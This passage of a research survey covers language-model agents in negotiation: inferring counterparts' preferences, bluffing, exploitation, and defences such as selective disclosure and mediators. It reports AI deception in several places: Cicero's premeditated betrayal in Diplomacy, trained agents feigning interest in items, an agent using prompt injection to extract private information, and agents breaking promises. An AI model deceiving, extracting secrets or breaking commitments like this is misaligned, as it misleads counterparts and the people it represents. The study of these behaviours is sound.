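| Poor allocation repeated in the next round | 23.1 per cent | 46.7 per cent |

The agents wasted less when they knew each other's projects, but they did not find the best allocation more often. They also became twice as likely to repeat an allocation they could have improved. They settled on a workable plan early and stopped looking for a better one.

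A language model that reviewed the transcripts found an agent not following its announced plan in 14.8 per cent of rounds with private projects and 13.8 per cent with visible ones. In some cases, the agent worked out a new purchase from scratch in its private reasoning, without mentioning its promise. Such an agent has understood its counterpart and reached an agreement, but still loses the benefit. *GENEGO* has some protection against this because it keeps a record of every offer it has made or agreed to.

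### Do better models negotiate better?

Two studies seem to contradict each other. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concluded that leading models match or outperform trained business students, while *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concluded that negotiating ability does not improve with better models.

Zhu and colleagues recruited students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5, with price as the only issue. In 68 completed negotiations, GPT-5 got 60.3 per cent of the surplus, the value a deal creates beyond what both sides would have had without one. The students always played the seller, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer.

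In the other exercise, students negotiated a job contract with seven issues, shortly after coaching on this kind of problem. They got 53.8 per cent of the surplus in 40 completed negotiations, not significantly more than GPT-5 got. These shares measure how the parties divided the value, but not how much they created.

Zhu and colleagues had each model negotiate a six-issue consulting contract with a copy of itself. They also tested a scaffold that tracks the counterpart's perspective and preferences in one part and plans goals and tactics for the round in another. The table shows normalized joint surplus for six of the thirteen models. Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 0.874.

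| Model | Alone | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The scaffold significantly helped the last four models but made no clear difference for GPT-5. The stronger models may already do something similar without instructions. Hua and colleagues' scaffold made an untrained model do worse, probably because that model was much smaller and had to produce all the reasoning along with its action. In *PieArena*, the added work led larger models to make more mistakes too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations in multi-issue negotiations were correct 80.0 per cent of the time without the scaffold and 56.8 per cent with it. Because the scaffold combines preference inference with planning, the experiment can't show which created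 the extra value.

Shah and colleagues studied the sale of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations. In existing data from people, the typical settlement was $230,000, the midpoint. The models' median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano.

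The researchers also fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y the offer. The parameter d is the centre of the offers, b is half the total movement, a is the speed of concession and c shifts its timing. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. If a negotiation lasts six turns and |a| is 0.66, a party makes most of its concessions within two turns and holds fairly firm for the other four, or two thirds of the negotiation. By this measure, people held firm for 64 to 72 per cent of the negotiation, compared with less than 1 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini as a buyer.

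Every price in the range creates the same joint value, so settling away from the midpoint doesn't show that a model negotiates badly. The same model played both roles, so the prices show only that it was weaker as a seller than as a buyer. Several sellers revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions, much like Hua and colleagues' untrained buyer.

In a second experiment, which is stronger evidence of a weakness, Shah and colleagues varied each side's alternatives and time pressure across six scenarios. A skilled negotiator should have held out for more in some than in others. Given full background information, GPT-4o mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six. GPT-4.1 nano settled between $233,800 and $235,000 in all six. The models barely used their own bargaining position, even though their instructions described it and they didn't have to infer it.

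The studies differ so much that they hardly contradict each other:

| | *PieArena* | *LLM Rationalis?* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One price, or several issues | One price |
| Models | Thirteen, including leading models of 2025 | Four small models from one company |
| Counterpart | Students, other models or a copy | A copy |
| Measure of success | Joint surplus and each side's share | Closeness to human prices and patterns of concession |

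Shah and colleagues tested no large model, so their claim about better models is broader than their evidence. On price alone, *TERMS-Bench* later found a wide gap between GPT-4o mini and the leading models.

In August 2026, Hua and colleagues published newer results that give some support to both verdicts. They ran four successive OpenAI models through the same six tasks. The table shows the results for four of these tasks and the average for all six.

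| Model | Second-hand goods (price) | Marketplace (price) | Objects | Job contract | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.540 | 0.804 | 0.653 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.671 | 0.596 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.577 | 0.727 | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0.590 | 0.708 |

The average did not improve from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 but rose sharply with GPT-5.5. About three quarters of that rise came from the two price tasks. In the marketplace, GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent of the available gain for its principal, leaving sellers almost nothing. Its results for dividing objects and negotiating a job contract were about the same as GPT-4.1's.

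In *PieArena*, by contrast, GPT-5 reached much higher joint value than GPT-4.1 on a contract with several issues. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. *PieArena* measured the combined value for two copies of the same model, which can both look for good trades and both benefit from them, while Hua and colleagues measured what one agent got for itself from a separate counterpart. More capable models are clearly better at claiming value on price. The evidence that they also create more value is promising, but it comes mainly from models negotiating with themselves. None of these comparisons includes the GPT-6 models that OpenAI has since released.

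### Which premise fails

The Salesforce experiment supplied the preferences, which guaranteed the first two premises of the case for inference. The third premise, that the negotiator acts on what it has inferred, was met only in a literal sense. The informed sellers changed their offers to please the buyer but asked for too little in return. The third premise should therefore require the negotiator to act on the inference in a way that serves its own interests.

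Hua and colleagues' untrained model also failed mainly at the third premise. It identified preferences correctly more often than not, but it conceded too readily and predicted replies poorly. Training improved how it acted far more than how accurately it inferred preferences. Liu and colleagues addressed the same weakness by testing offers before making them, though their method predicts the counterpart's behaviour instead of estimating their preferences.

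In *Talk is Cheap*, agents with full knowledge of each other's projects still failed at the third premise. Some settled too early on an allocation they could have improved, and others broke the agreement when they made their purchases.

*PieArena* and *LLM Rationalis?* didn't compare the agents' beliefs with the counterpart's true preferences, so they show less precisely where the failure occurred. GPT-5's results suggest that no premise failed badly for it, unless it did well through firmness alone. The small models in the house sale ignored even their own alternatives and deadlines, so a more accurate view of the counterpart probably wouldn't have helped them much.

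These studies hardly tested the fourth premise, that the counterpart doesn't respond by hiding its preferences or misleading the negotiator. The car buyers in the Salesforce experiment didn't know when the seller had a list of their preferences, and had no reason to disguise them. Liu and colleagues' agent did well against counterparts that learned from earlier negotiations, but learning from experience is different from deliberately misleading an agent that tries to predict their replies.

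## How the same inference is used against the counterpart

The car sellers in the Salesforce experiment used their knowledge of the buyer mostly to please her. A less generous seller could use such knowledge against her. If he knows the least she would accept, he can offer only that. If he knows how she interprets offers, he can make one that misleads her about what he wants. And if he knows she hates to leave without a deal, he can keep refusing until she gives in.

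These methods require different knowledge. To push a counterpart to their reservation value, a negotiator needs a good estimate of that value. To plant a false belief about their own priorities, a negotiator needs some idea of what the counterpart will conclude from an offer, which is second-order theory of mind. To exploit a counterpart's disposition, a negotiator may only need to know what kind of counterpart they are facing.

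### Pushing the counterpart to its reservation value

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied how much information ten language models had about the other side and kept everything else the same. In one experiment, two copies of a model took turns bargaining over the price of a single item, and the last message could only accept or reject. Both copies received either coarse information (only whether a profitable price existed) or full information (exactly what the item was worth to each side).

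In the shortest version, one agent named a price and the other accepted or rejected it. When GPT-5.1 named the price as the seller, it got 68.8 per cent of the gain with coarse information and 97.3 per cent with full information. When the buyer named the price, the seller's share fell from 27.4 to 0.4 per cent. These averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. They match the theory for a single price, in which a seller who knows the buyer's value asks for just under it.

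Longer talks protected some models. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal by how evenly it divided the gain:

N = 4x(1 − x)

Here x is the seller's share, so an even split scores 1 and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's deals averaged 0.24 when the agents had two messages and 0.92 when they had six. Grok 4.7's deals were still lopsided with six messages, where full information raised its agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent but lowered the average score of its deals from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly the score of a 96 to 4 split. If a deal would otherwise have failed, a party that gets 4 per cent of it is slightly better off, so not all of these deals were exploitative.

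GPT-5.1 often made its toughest demand when the counterpart could no longer make a counteroffer. With full information, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached an offer in the fifth message, and in 13 of those it asked for more than before. With coarse information, only 5 negotiations got that far, and it raised its demand in 2 of them.

In a second experiment, two agents exchanged two resources, so they could create value as well as claim it. With only coarse information, meaning which resource the counterpart valued more, two copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, but with exact values they achieved 90.8 per cent. The loss was larger in markets where the agent that moved second had more scope to exploit the other. In those markets, full information raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and cut the first agent's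 by 22.5. In the 90 to 40 deal between the bicycle shop's owner and her supplier, the winner also gained less than the loser gave up.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it improves the proposer's result but lowers both the counterpart's gain and the joint gain compared with the previous offer. In those markets, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. The agents were copies of one model and had equal information. The loser therefore did worse because the values the experimenters had assigned gave its counterpart more opportunity to gain at its expense, not because it reasoned less well.

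Other models used the same information to benefit both sides. Claude Sonnet 5 missed many good trades when it had only the ranking. With the exact values, the joint gain rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum, and both agents did better in every type of market.

When all the traders push for a better price, they may fail to reach a deal. In a third experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. They knew either the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs (coarse information) or the exact figures (full information). With full information, sellers set their prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Grok 4.7's agents captured 97.4 per cent of the possible gains with coarse information but only 62.1 per cent with full information.

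The experimenters supplied these values, but a real negotiator would have to infer them, and the evidence so far suggests that language models estimate reservation values badly. The results therefore show how agents use an accurate estimate, not whether they can make one. In most of the tests, both sides also had the same information. When only one side in the price negotiation knew the exact values, it could still get less than the other side if the other side made the first offer.

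### Planting a false belief

Language agents learned to mislead counterparts about their priorities as early as 2017. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook collected a large set of negotiations between people and trained agents to imitate them. The two sides had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which each side valued differently. The researchers then trained the agents to maximise their own scores. Although nobody had programmed them to do so, some agents began to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them and later gave up those items as if making a concession.

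This trick works on any counterpart that takes insistence as a sign of value, including programs that infer priorities from the order of concessions. The 2017 agents discovered it by trial and error, without needing to reason about beliefs. De Weerd's second-order agents could work out a misleading offer in advance, but they faced counterparts that did not expect to be misled.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, analysed what happens when the counterpart does expect it. In their simulation, a buyer values an apple and an orange at amounts that add up to 10. The two fruits lie in opposite directions, at distances that also add up to 10, and every step costs her a point. She walks to one of them and eats it. The seller sees her choice and knows the distances, but doesn't know her tastes. He then sets prices for another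 apple and another orange, again adding up to 10, and she has to buy one. He earns the price, and her total result is

U = value of first fruit − distance + value of second fruit − price

Buyers and sellers differ in how deeply they reason, and each assumes the other reasons exactly one step less deeply. Alon and colleagues number these levels from −1, so their numbers are one lower than the orders of theory of mind in the table.

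| Order | Role | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Buyer | Takes the fruit that is worth more after the walk and ignores the seller |
| First | Seller | Infers her tastes from her choice and sets prices accordingly |
| Second | Buyer | Chooses the first fruit partly for what the seller will infer from it |
| Third | Seller | Disregards choices that a bluffing buyer would also make |
| Fourth | Buyer | Looks for bluffs that a suspicious seller would still believe |

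Suppose the apple is 8 steps away and the orange is 2 steps away. A zero-order buyer fetches the apple only if it is worth more than 8 to her, because otherwise the orange would leave her better off. The first-order seller works this out and charges just under 8 for the next apple. She buys it, and he gets most of its value.

A second-order buyer can exploit that reasoning. Suppose now that the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and that the orange is worth 9.5 to her and the apple 0.5. (These figures ignore the randomness that Alon and colleagues build into the buyers' choices.) If she fetches the orange, she gains 0.5, but the seller infers that she values oranges at more than 9. He charges nearly 9 for the second one, so her total is about 1. If she eats the apple instead, she loses 0.5, but the seller thinks she may well like apples and charges about 5 for either fruit. She then buys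 the orange and ends with about 4.

The buyer gains 3 points from the bluff, all at the expense of the seller, who earns about 4 fewer than he would have without it. The other point is lost because she ate a fruit she didn't want in order to mislead him, so joint value falls from 10 to 9.

The third-order seller expects the bluff. He and the first-order seller both use Bayesian inference, but with different likelihoods. The first-order seller assumes the buyer takes what she likes, while the third-order seller assumes she might be bluffing. A bluffing buyer takes the nearby apple whatever her tastes, so her choice is equally likely under all of them and the third-order seller's belief about her tastes doesn't change.

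Alon and colleagues measure this distrust by how far a choice moves the seller's beliefs, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = ∫ p(r | choice) log [p(r | choice) / p(r)] dr

Here r is the apple's value to the buyer. In the first example, the choice of a distant apple narrows the possible values from 0–10 to 8–10, so D is log 5, or 1.61. In the second, the first-order seller narrows them only to 1–10, so D is 0.11. For the third-order seller, D is 0.

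The third-order seller distrusts the bluff and so avoids the false conclusion, but he also charges about 5 for each fruit, so the buyer still gets her orange cheaply. He still believes signals that take a lot of effort. If she walks a long way for an apple when an orange is close by, he is even more convinced than a first-order seller would be that she prefers apples, because a bluffer would have taken the orange.

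Fourth-order reasoning adds little. A fourth-order buyer can bluff only slightly, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise behaves much like the second-order buyer. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in settings like theirs. The buyer has only one chance to mislead in this game, so the contest might last longer in a real negotiation with many offers.

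In the simulation, the fourth premise of the case for inference fails in two ways. The buyer misleads a seller who draws inferences from her choices, and the seller then stops drawing them. In a negotiation over several issues, that distrust would do more harm than it does here. If the supplier has met many buyers who invent deadlines, he may disregard the shop owner's request for frames by April, even if it is honest. They would then miss the chance to trade early delivery for better payment terms.

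Distrust can also be mistaken. The simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* included overly cautious agents that came to believe an honest partner was trying to trick them, and lost out as a result. A third-order seller would make this error with a zero-order buyer, because the seller always assumes the buyer is second-order.

The amount of deception a population will sustain depends partly on the cost of deceiving. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2020) built a model in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Deeper reasoning is costly, but in some encounters it lets an individual deceive a shallower reasoner about their preferences and intentions. Under certain assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost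 of deception. If software lowers the cost of this kind of reasoning, fewer efficient outcomes would meet that condition.

Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind does not produce deception by itself. Their buyer misleads the seller because a lower price benefits her and reduces his income. They rewarded her only for her total result, not for deceiving him.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero (2022), a program its makers wanted to be honest, started a long dispute about what honesty requires. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players talk privately and then all move at the same time. Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, planned its own moves around those predictions, and wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those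 who played more than one game.

Meta's researchers reported training Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to. Alon and colleagues describe it as explicitly barred from lying, and also cite it as an example of a program that learned to withhold information, or at least not to reveal all of it.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, dispute the claim that Cicero was honest. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. In other cases they describe, Cicero made an alliance and later broke it because its plans had changed. Requiring messages to match the sender's current plan can prevent false statements about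 the next move, but it doesn't prevent the sender from breaking a promise when the plan changes.

A further analysis, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), attributes less of Cicero's success to deception. In about two dozen games against people, Cicero won through strong tactics and was limited in both deception and persuasion. Both analyses could be right, because Cicero may have sometimes deceived players without owing most of its victories to deception.

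### Playing on a disposition

A negotiator who knows that a counterpart finds it hard to refuse doesn't need to estimate its limit. The AI company Anthropic let a modified version of its model Claude run a small shop, and employees goaded it into selling goods at a substantial loss. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom talked another AI shop agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

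These are anecdotes about people who were having fun, but they show how this method differs from the others. A counterpart that knows its reservation value and sticks to it can do no worse than that value, whereas a shop that gives away its stock ends up worse off than if it had stayed closed. The customers only had to work out that the agent would give in if they kept talking, not what the goods had cost. Agents that announce their own budget, as untrained buyers often do, are even easier to exploit.

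MIT researchers tested dispositions on a much larger scale in an international competition, described in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In February 2025, participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents and could test them first on the sale of a used lamp. The agents then met in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The organisers measured the joint value of the deals, the value each agent claimed, the impression it made on its counterpart and its efficiency.

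Warm agents were more likely to reach a deal and generally did better, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Dominant agents could get good terms when they reached a deal, but their counterparts more often left without one. One agent, instructed to use ruthless tactics and to treat winning as all that mattered, was refused so often that it also struggled to claim value, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

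The agent "Therapist 2.0" was told that it was a therapist, not a negotiator, and that its main goal was to build rapport. It was also told to use everything it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming value, and its counterparts had a good impression of it. An agent can therefore draw out a counterpart's interests for its own benefit without seeming hostile. It is unclear whether the counterparts did worse as a result, because the deals also created more value.

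The competition's overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by working through its own goals, the possible trades and the counterpart's priorities. Another agent that was very good at claiming value tricked counterparts into revealing private information.

Participants chose their own instructions, so the results are associations. Someone who thought to make an agent warm may also have written better instructions in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less if one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however the other behaves.

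### When unequal agents trade for people

Unlike the shop owner, who can refuse an offer she dislikes, someone who sends an agent may never see the offers. In December 2025, Anthropic had agents trade the personal belongings of 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and what prices they had in mind. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system, with no human involvement until people met to exchange the goods.

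Anthropic ran the market four times with the same employees. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees carried out only the deals from one of the Opus runs, in which agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total.

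| Comparison | Advantage of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was about $20, so the price differences amount to 12 or 13 per cent. Some were much larger. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

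The people with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice, since someone who sells a bicycle for $38 has no reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378). Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they compared the goods they would have bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. That split is also compatible with no preference, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people didn't see the difference.

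Instructions made little difference in *Project Deal*. Some employees told their agents to be nice to colleagues and others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. In the MIT competition, differences in agents' instructions were associated with large differences in results, but participants there wrote and tested whole strategies, while the employees in *Project Deal* mostly mentioned a preferred style in passing.

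In September 2026, Anthropic followed up with a more controlled market, *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in about five minutes what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and this ranking agreed with their agent's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

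The agents traded well, but the results fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An agent that understands every other trader can still get the wrong book if it misunderstands what its own principal wants. Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in *Project Deal*, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

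A Yale analysis from December 2026 covers 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The university says it gives some of the clearest answers yet about which model comes out ahead and why (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). The announcement does not name the models or the winner, so readers can learn little from it yet beyond the size of the test.

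Project Deal shows unequal outcomes, and Project Swap shows that the choice of model matters, but neither isolates inference about the counterpart as the cause. A stronger model may also open with a more ambitious price, hold firm for longer, find more potential buyers or make fewer mistakes. In Project Deal, for example, Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku first asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Much of the gap existed before either agent had seen a reply, and competition among several buyers then raised Opus's price. To show that theory of mind caused such a gap, an experiment would have to measure what each agent believed about its counterpart and vary those beliefs separately from its bargaining style.

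### Where hard bargaining ends

Many negotiators would see nothing wrong with most of this. The supplier isn't responsible for the shop's profits, and if he correctly guesses that the owner needs the frames by April, he may charge more because of it. That objection is sound but limited. Exploitation, as defined earlier, refers to an effect on the counterpart, and a negotiator can cause it without saying or suggesting anything false.

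Deception concerns how the counterpart came to believe something. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines a lie as a sentence that the speaker believes to be false and says so that someone else will believe it. By that definition, Alon's bluffing buyer doesn't lie, because she says nothing at all. She still deceives the seller, since she chooses the apple in order to give him a false idea of her tastes. Four moves in the bicycle negotiation show where the line falls:

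| Move | False statement | Attempt to create a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier infers her deadline and raises the price of early delivery | No | No |
| He doesn't mention that his warehouse is full | No | No |
| She insists on a long warranty that she doesn't want, to give it up later | No | Yes |
| She invents an offer from another maker | Yes | Yes |

Taking a larger share becomes deception at the third move. Silence about the warehouse is harder to classify if he knows she believes it is empty and is counting on it, but he has done nothing to make her think so.

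People disagree most about false statements of one's own limit, such as "I can't go above 400 euros". In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), the business writer Albert Carr defended such bluffs by comparing business to poker, where nobody expects the truth from the other players. The American Bar Association's rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, but under the official commentary, statements about price and acceptable settlements ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. Meta's stated standard for Cicero was stricter, ruling out lies but allowing silence. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic* cites research showing that most people disapprove of lying, or at least believe that most others do.

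Carr's defence depends on both sides knowing that they are playing poker. Two experienced purchasing managers probably know this. It is much less clear that the same is true of an employee who told an agent in a short interview to be nice to colleagues, or of an agent that models its counterparts as broadly truthful. The comparison also doesn't cover an agent like "Therapist 2.0", which worked partly by giving its counterparts the impression that it wasn't playing.

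## Ways to protect a party whose preferences can be inferred

A party can limit what a counterpart gains from inferring its preferences, but most ways of doing so cause some deals to be lost. The simplest way is to choose what to reveal.

### Revealing priorities but not limits

A negotiator who hides all her preferences gives the counterpart little to exploit, but also no information for finding trades that benefit both sides. *Selective disclosure* is a compromise in which she reveals her priorities but not her reservation value. In the earlier example of delivery and payment terms, knowing the supplier's priorities created value, whereas knowing his reservation value only helped the buyer claim it.

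Suppose the supplier tells the buyer that he assigns 80 points to payment and 20 to delivery, but not that he would accept any deal worth 40. She wants all of the delivery issue and considers demanding a share x of the payment issue as well, in a single final offer. That offer would be worth 80 + 20x to her and 80(1 − x) to him. If she thinks his limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 80, she expects him to accept with probability 1 − x. If he refuses, she falls back on her alternative, which is worth 40. On average she gets

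(1 − x)(80 + 20x) + 40x = 80 − 20x − 20x²

This is highest when x is 0, so her best proposal is the trade that gives each of them 80. Demanding a tenth of the payment issue would bring her 2 more points but add a 10 per cent risk of losing 40.

The supplier loses this protection as his counterpart estimates his limit more precisely. If she knows that it lies between 30 and 50 points, she can safely demand three eighths of the payment issue. She then gets 87.5 points and he gets 50, which is no more than he had when neither knew anything about the other.

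Language models still estimate reservation values badly, so for now a party benefits from disclosing selectively. In Erdogan and colleagues' exchange game, GPT-6 Sol could trade well with only a ranking of priorities, but Claude Sonnet 5 could not. For people, Thompson's results favour revealing interests, but Murnighan and colleagues' results count against it.

Selective disclosure doesn't help if price is the only issue, because the limit is then the only thing left to reveal. Keeping the limit secret prevents some worthwhile deals, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies. Selective disclosure also works less well when a priority is very strong, because a counterpart who knows how strong it is knows how much to demand for it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who would happily give ten oranges for an apple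 but plays the preference down to give only five. The bicycle shop's owner has this problem with her deadline. She can fairly safely say "Delivery matters more to me than payment", but "the frames are nearly worthless to me in May" comes close to stating her limit.

An agent also has to keep its principal's information private. Hua and colleagues' untrained buyer revealed its budget in most of its opening messages. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that one agent in the MIT competition tried to extract private information from a counterpart through *prompt injection*, which means inserting instructions to the other model into a message. A principal could prevent the agent from leaking its limit by telling the agent only its priorities, but the principal would then have to approve every deal and would lose much of the convenience of using an agent.

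### Noticing that something is wrong

The suspicious seller in the apple and orange game saw through a bluff because he reasoned more deeply than the buyer. A party that reasons less deeply than its counterpart can't do this, because its model of the counterpart leaves out the reasoning behind the trick. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that doesn't require the victim to understand the trick.

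In the main simulation, a sender divides one unit of money in each of 12 rounds. The receiver accepts or rejects each offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing for that round. The receiver uses first-order theory of mind and believes the sender is one of three simple types. Two types start with offers near zero and raise them after a rejection, up to a limit, so the receiver gains by rejecting low offers. The third type makes offers at random. Rejecting these doesn't raise later offers, so the receiver accepts whatever it gets.

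A second-order sender exploits this by posing as the random type. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the other two types would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. Bayesian inference doesn't expose it, because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers each time, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other run. The deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected it to.

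The defence adds two checks for each type the receiver has in mind:

- **Pattern.** A random sender should make each offer about one time in eleven, so a sender that has offered a tenth in six rounds out of twelve doesn't fit. For types that react to rejections, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files. It then checks whether the real sequence shrinks by a similar amount. Repetitive sequences shrink more.
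- **Earnings.** The receiver compares its total so far with the range of totals it would expect from that type.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When no type is left, it concludes that its model can't describe the sender, and it rejects every further offer. This works as a threat because it hurts both sides. The sender can simulate the receiver, so it predicts the boycott and makes higher and more varied offers to delay it. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

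The gap can shrink without the receiver earning more. Against the less demanding of two deceptive senders, some settings of the checks left the receiver's income about the same as without them, and others cut it by more than half. The more demanding sender wanted to keep at least half of the money and dealt with the receiver only when the checks were loose. Alon and colleagues describe the outcome as more equitable but potentially less lucrative.

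The checks do the most harm when the partner is innocent. With strict settings, the receiver mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and stopped dealing with it. The receiver gave up its income from the remaining rounds for no benefit, since a random sender doesn't respond to threats. No single setting was best against all the senders.

The problem gets worse if deceivers are rare. Suppose that one counterpart in ten is manipulative, and that a check catches 80 per cent of manipulators but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. Out of 100 counterparts, it flags 8 manipulators and 9 honest people, so more than half of the boycotts hit honest people. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow milder responses. If her supplier's terms keep turning out worse than she expected, the shop owner might get a second quote instead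 of refusing to buy from him again. But she needs several deals with him before she can notice a pattern.

### Letting a third party see both sides

A mediator who learns both sides' preferences in confidence can propose a trade without telling either side what the other said. Knowing both sides' preferences can help a lot, as it did for the single model with full information in *Talk is Cheap*.

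The parties may still lie to the mediator. Suppose the mediator looks for an efficient deal that gives buyer and supplier equal points according to their own reports. If both are honest, each gets 80. If the supplier claims that delivery is worth 40 points to him instead of 20, and payment 60 instead of 80, the mediator gives him all of payment and, as compensation, a sixth of delivery. His true score rises from 80 to 83, while the buyer's falls to 67.

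A bigger lie could ruin the deal for him. If he claims that delivery is worth 81 to him, the mediator concludes that he values it more than she does. It then gives him most of the delivery issue and gives her all of payment, which leaves him with about 12 real points. He can exaggerate safely only if he has a good idea of her weights, so keeping them confidential also makes it riskier for him to lie. If price is the only issue, no mediator can avoid the limit on efficient trade.

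The decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985 that parties bring in a mediator after they have signed. Each tells the mediator in confidence what it cares about, and the mediator looks for a contract that both would prefer. Either side can veto the proposal, in which case the signed contract stands. Raiffa called the result a *post-settlement settlement*. If the buyer and supplier have signed a contract that splits both issues evenly, neither can end up with less than 50 points, so they risk less by being more open. The agents in *Mind or Message?* left a fifth of the joint value unclaimed, so they would have had plenty to gain from such a second round.

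The procedure recovers wasted value but does not undo exploitation. The deal that gave the buyer 90 points and the supplier 40 is already on the Pareto frontier, so she would veto any change that helped him. Parties who know a second round is coming may also fight harder over the first contract, because it sets the minimum each can get from the second.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

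A party that concedes first and expects something in return later also needs protection against a broken promise. Wyse and colleagues tested whether language agents could protect themselves with binding contracts in CT-Bench, a variant of Colored Trails published in July 2026. Two copies of a model start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each has 14 chips of its own colour and must give up a chip of the same colour as the tile to enter a red or blue tile. A player that arrives gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

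The players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can break these promises. Without contracts, the six models broke 32 per cent of them on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent, and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94 per cent.

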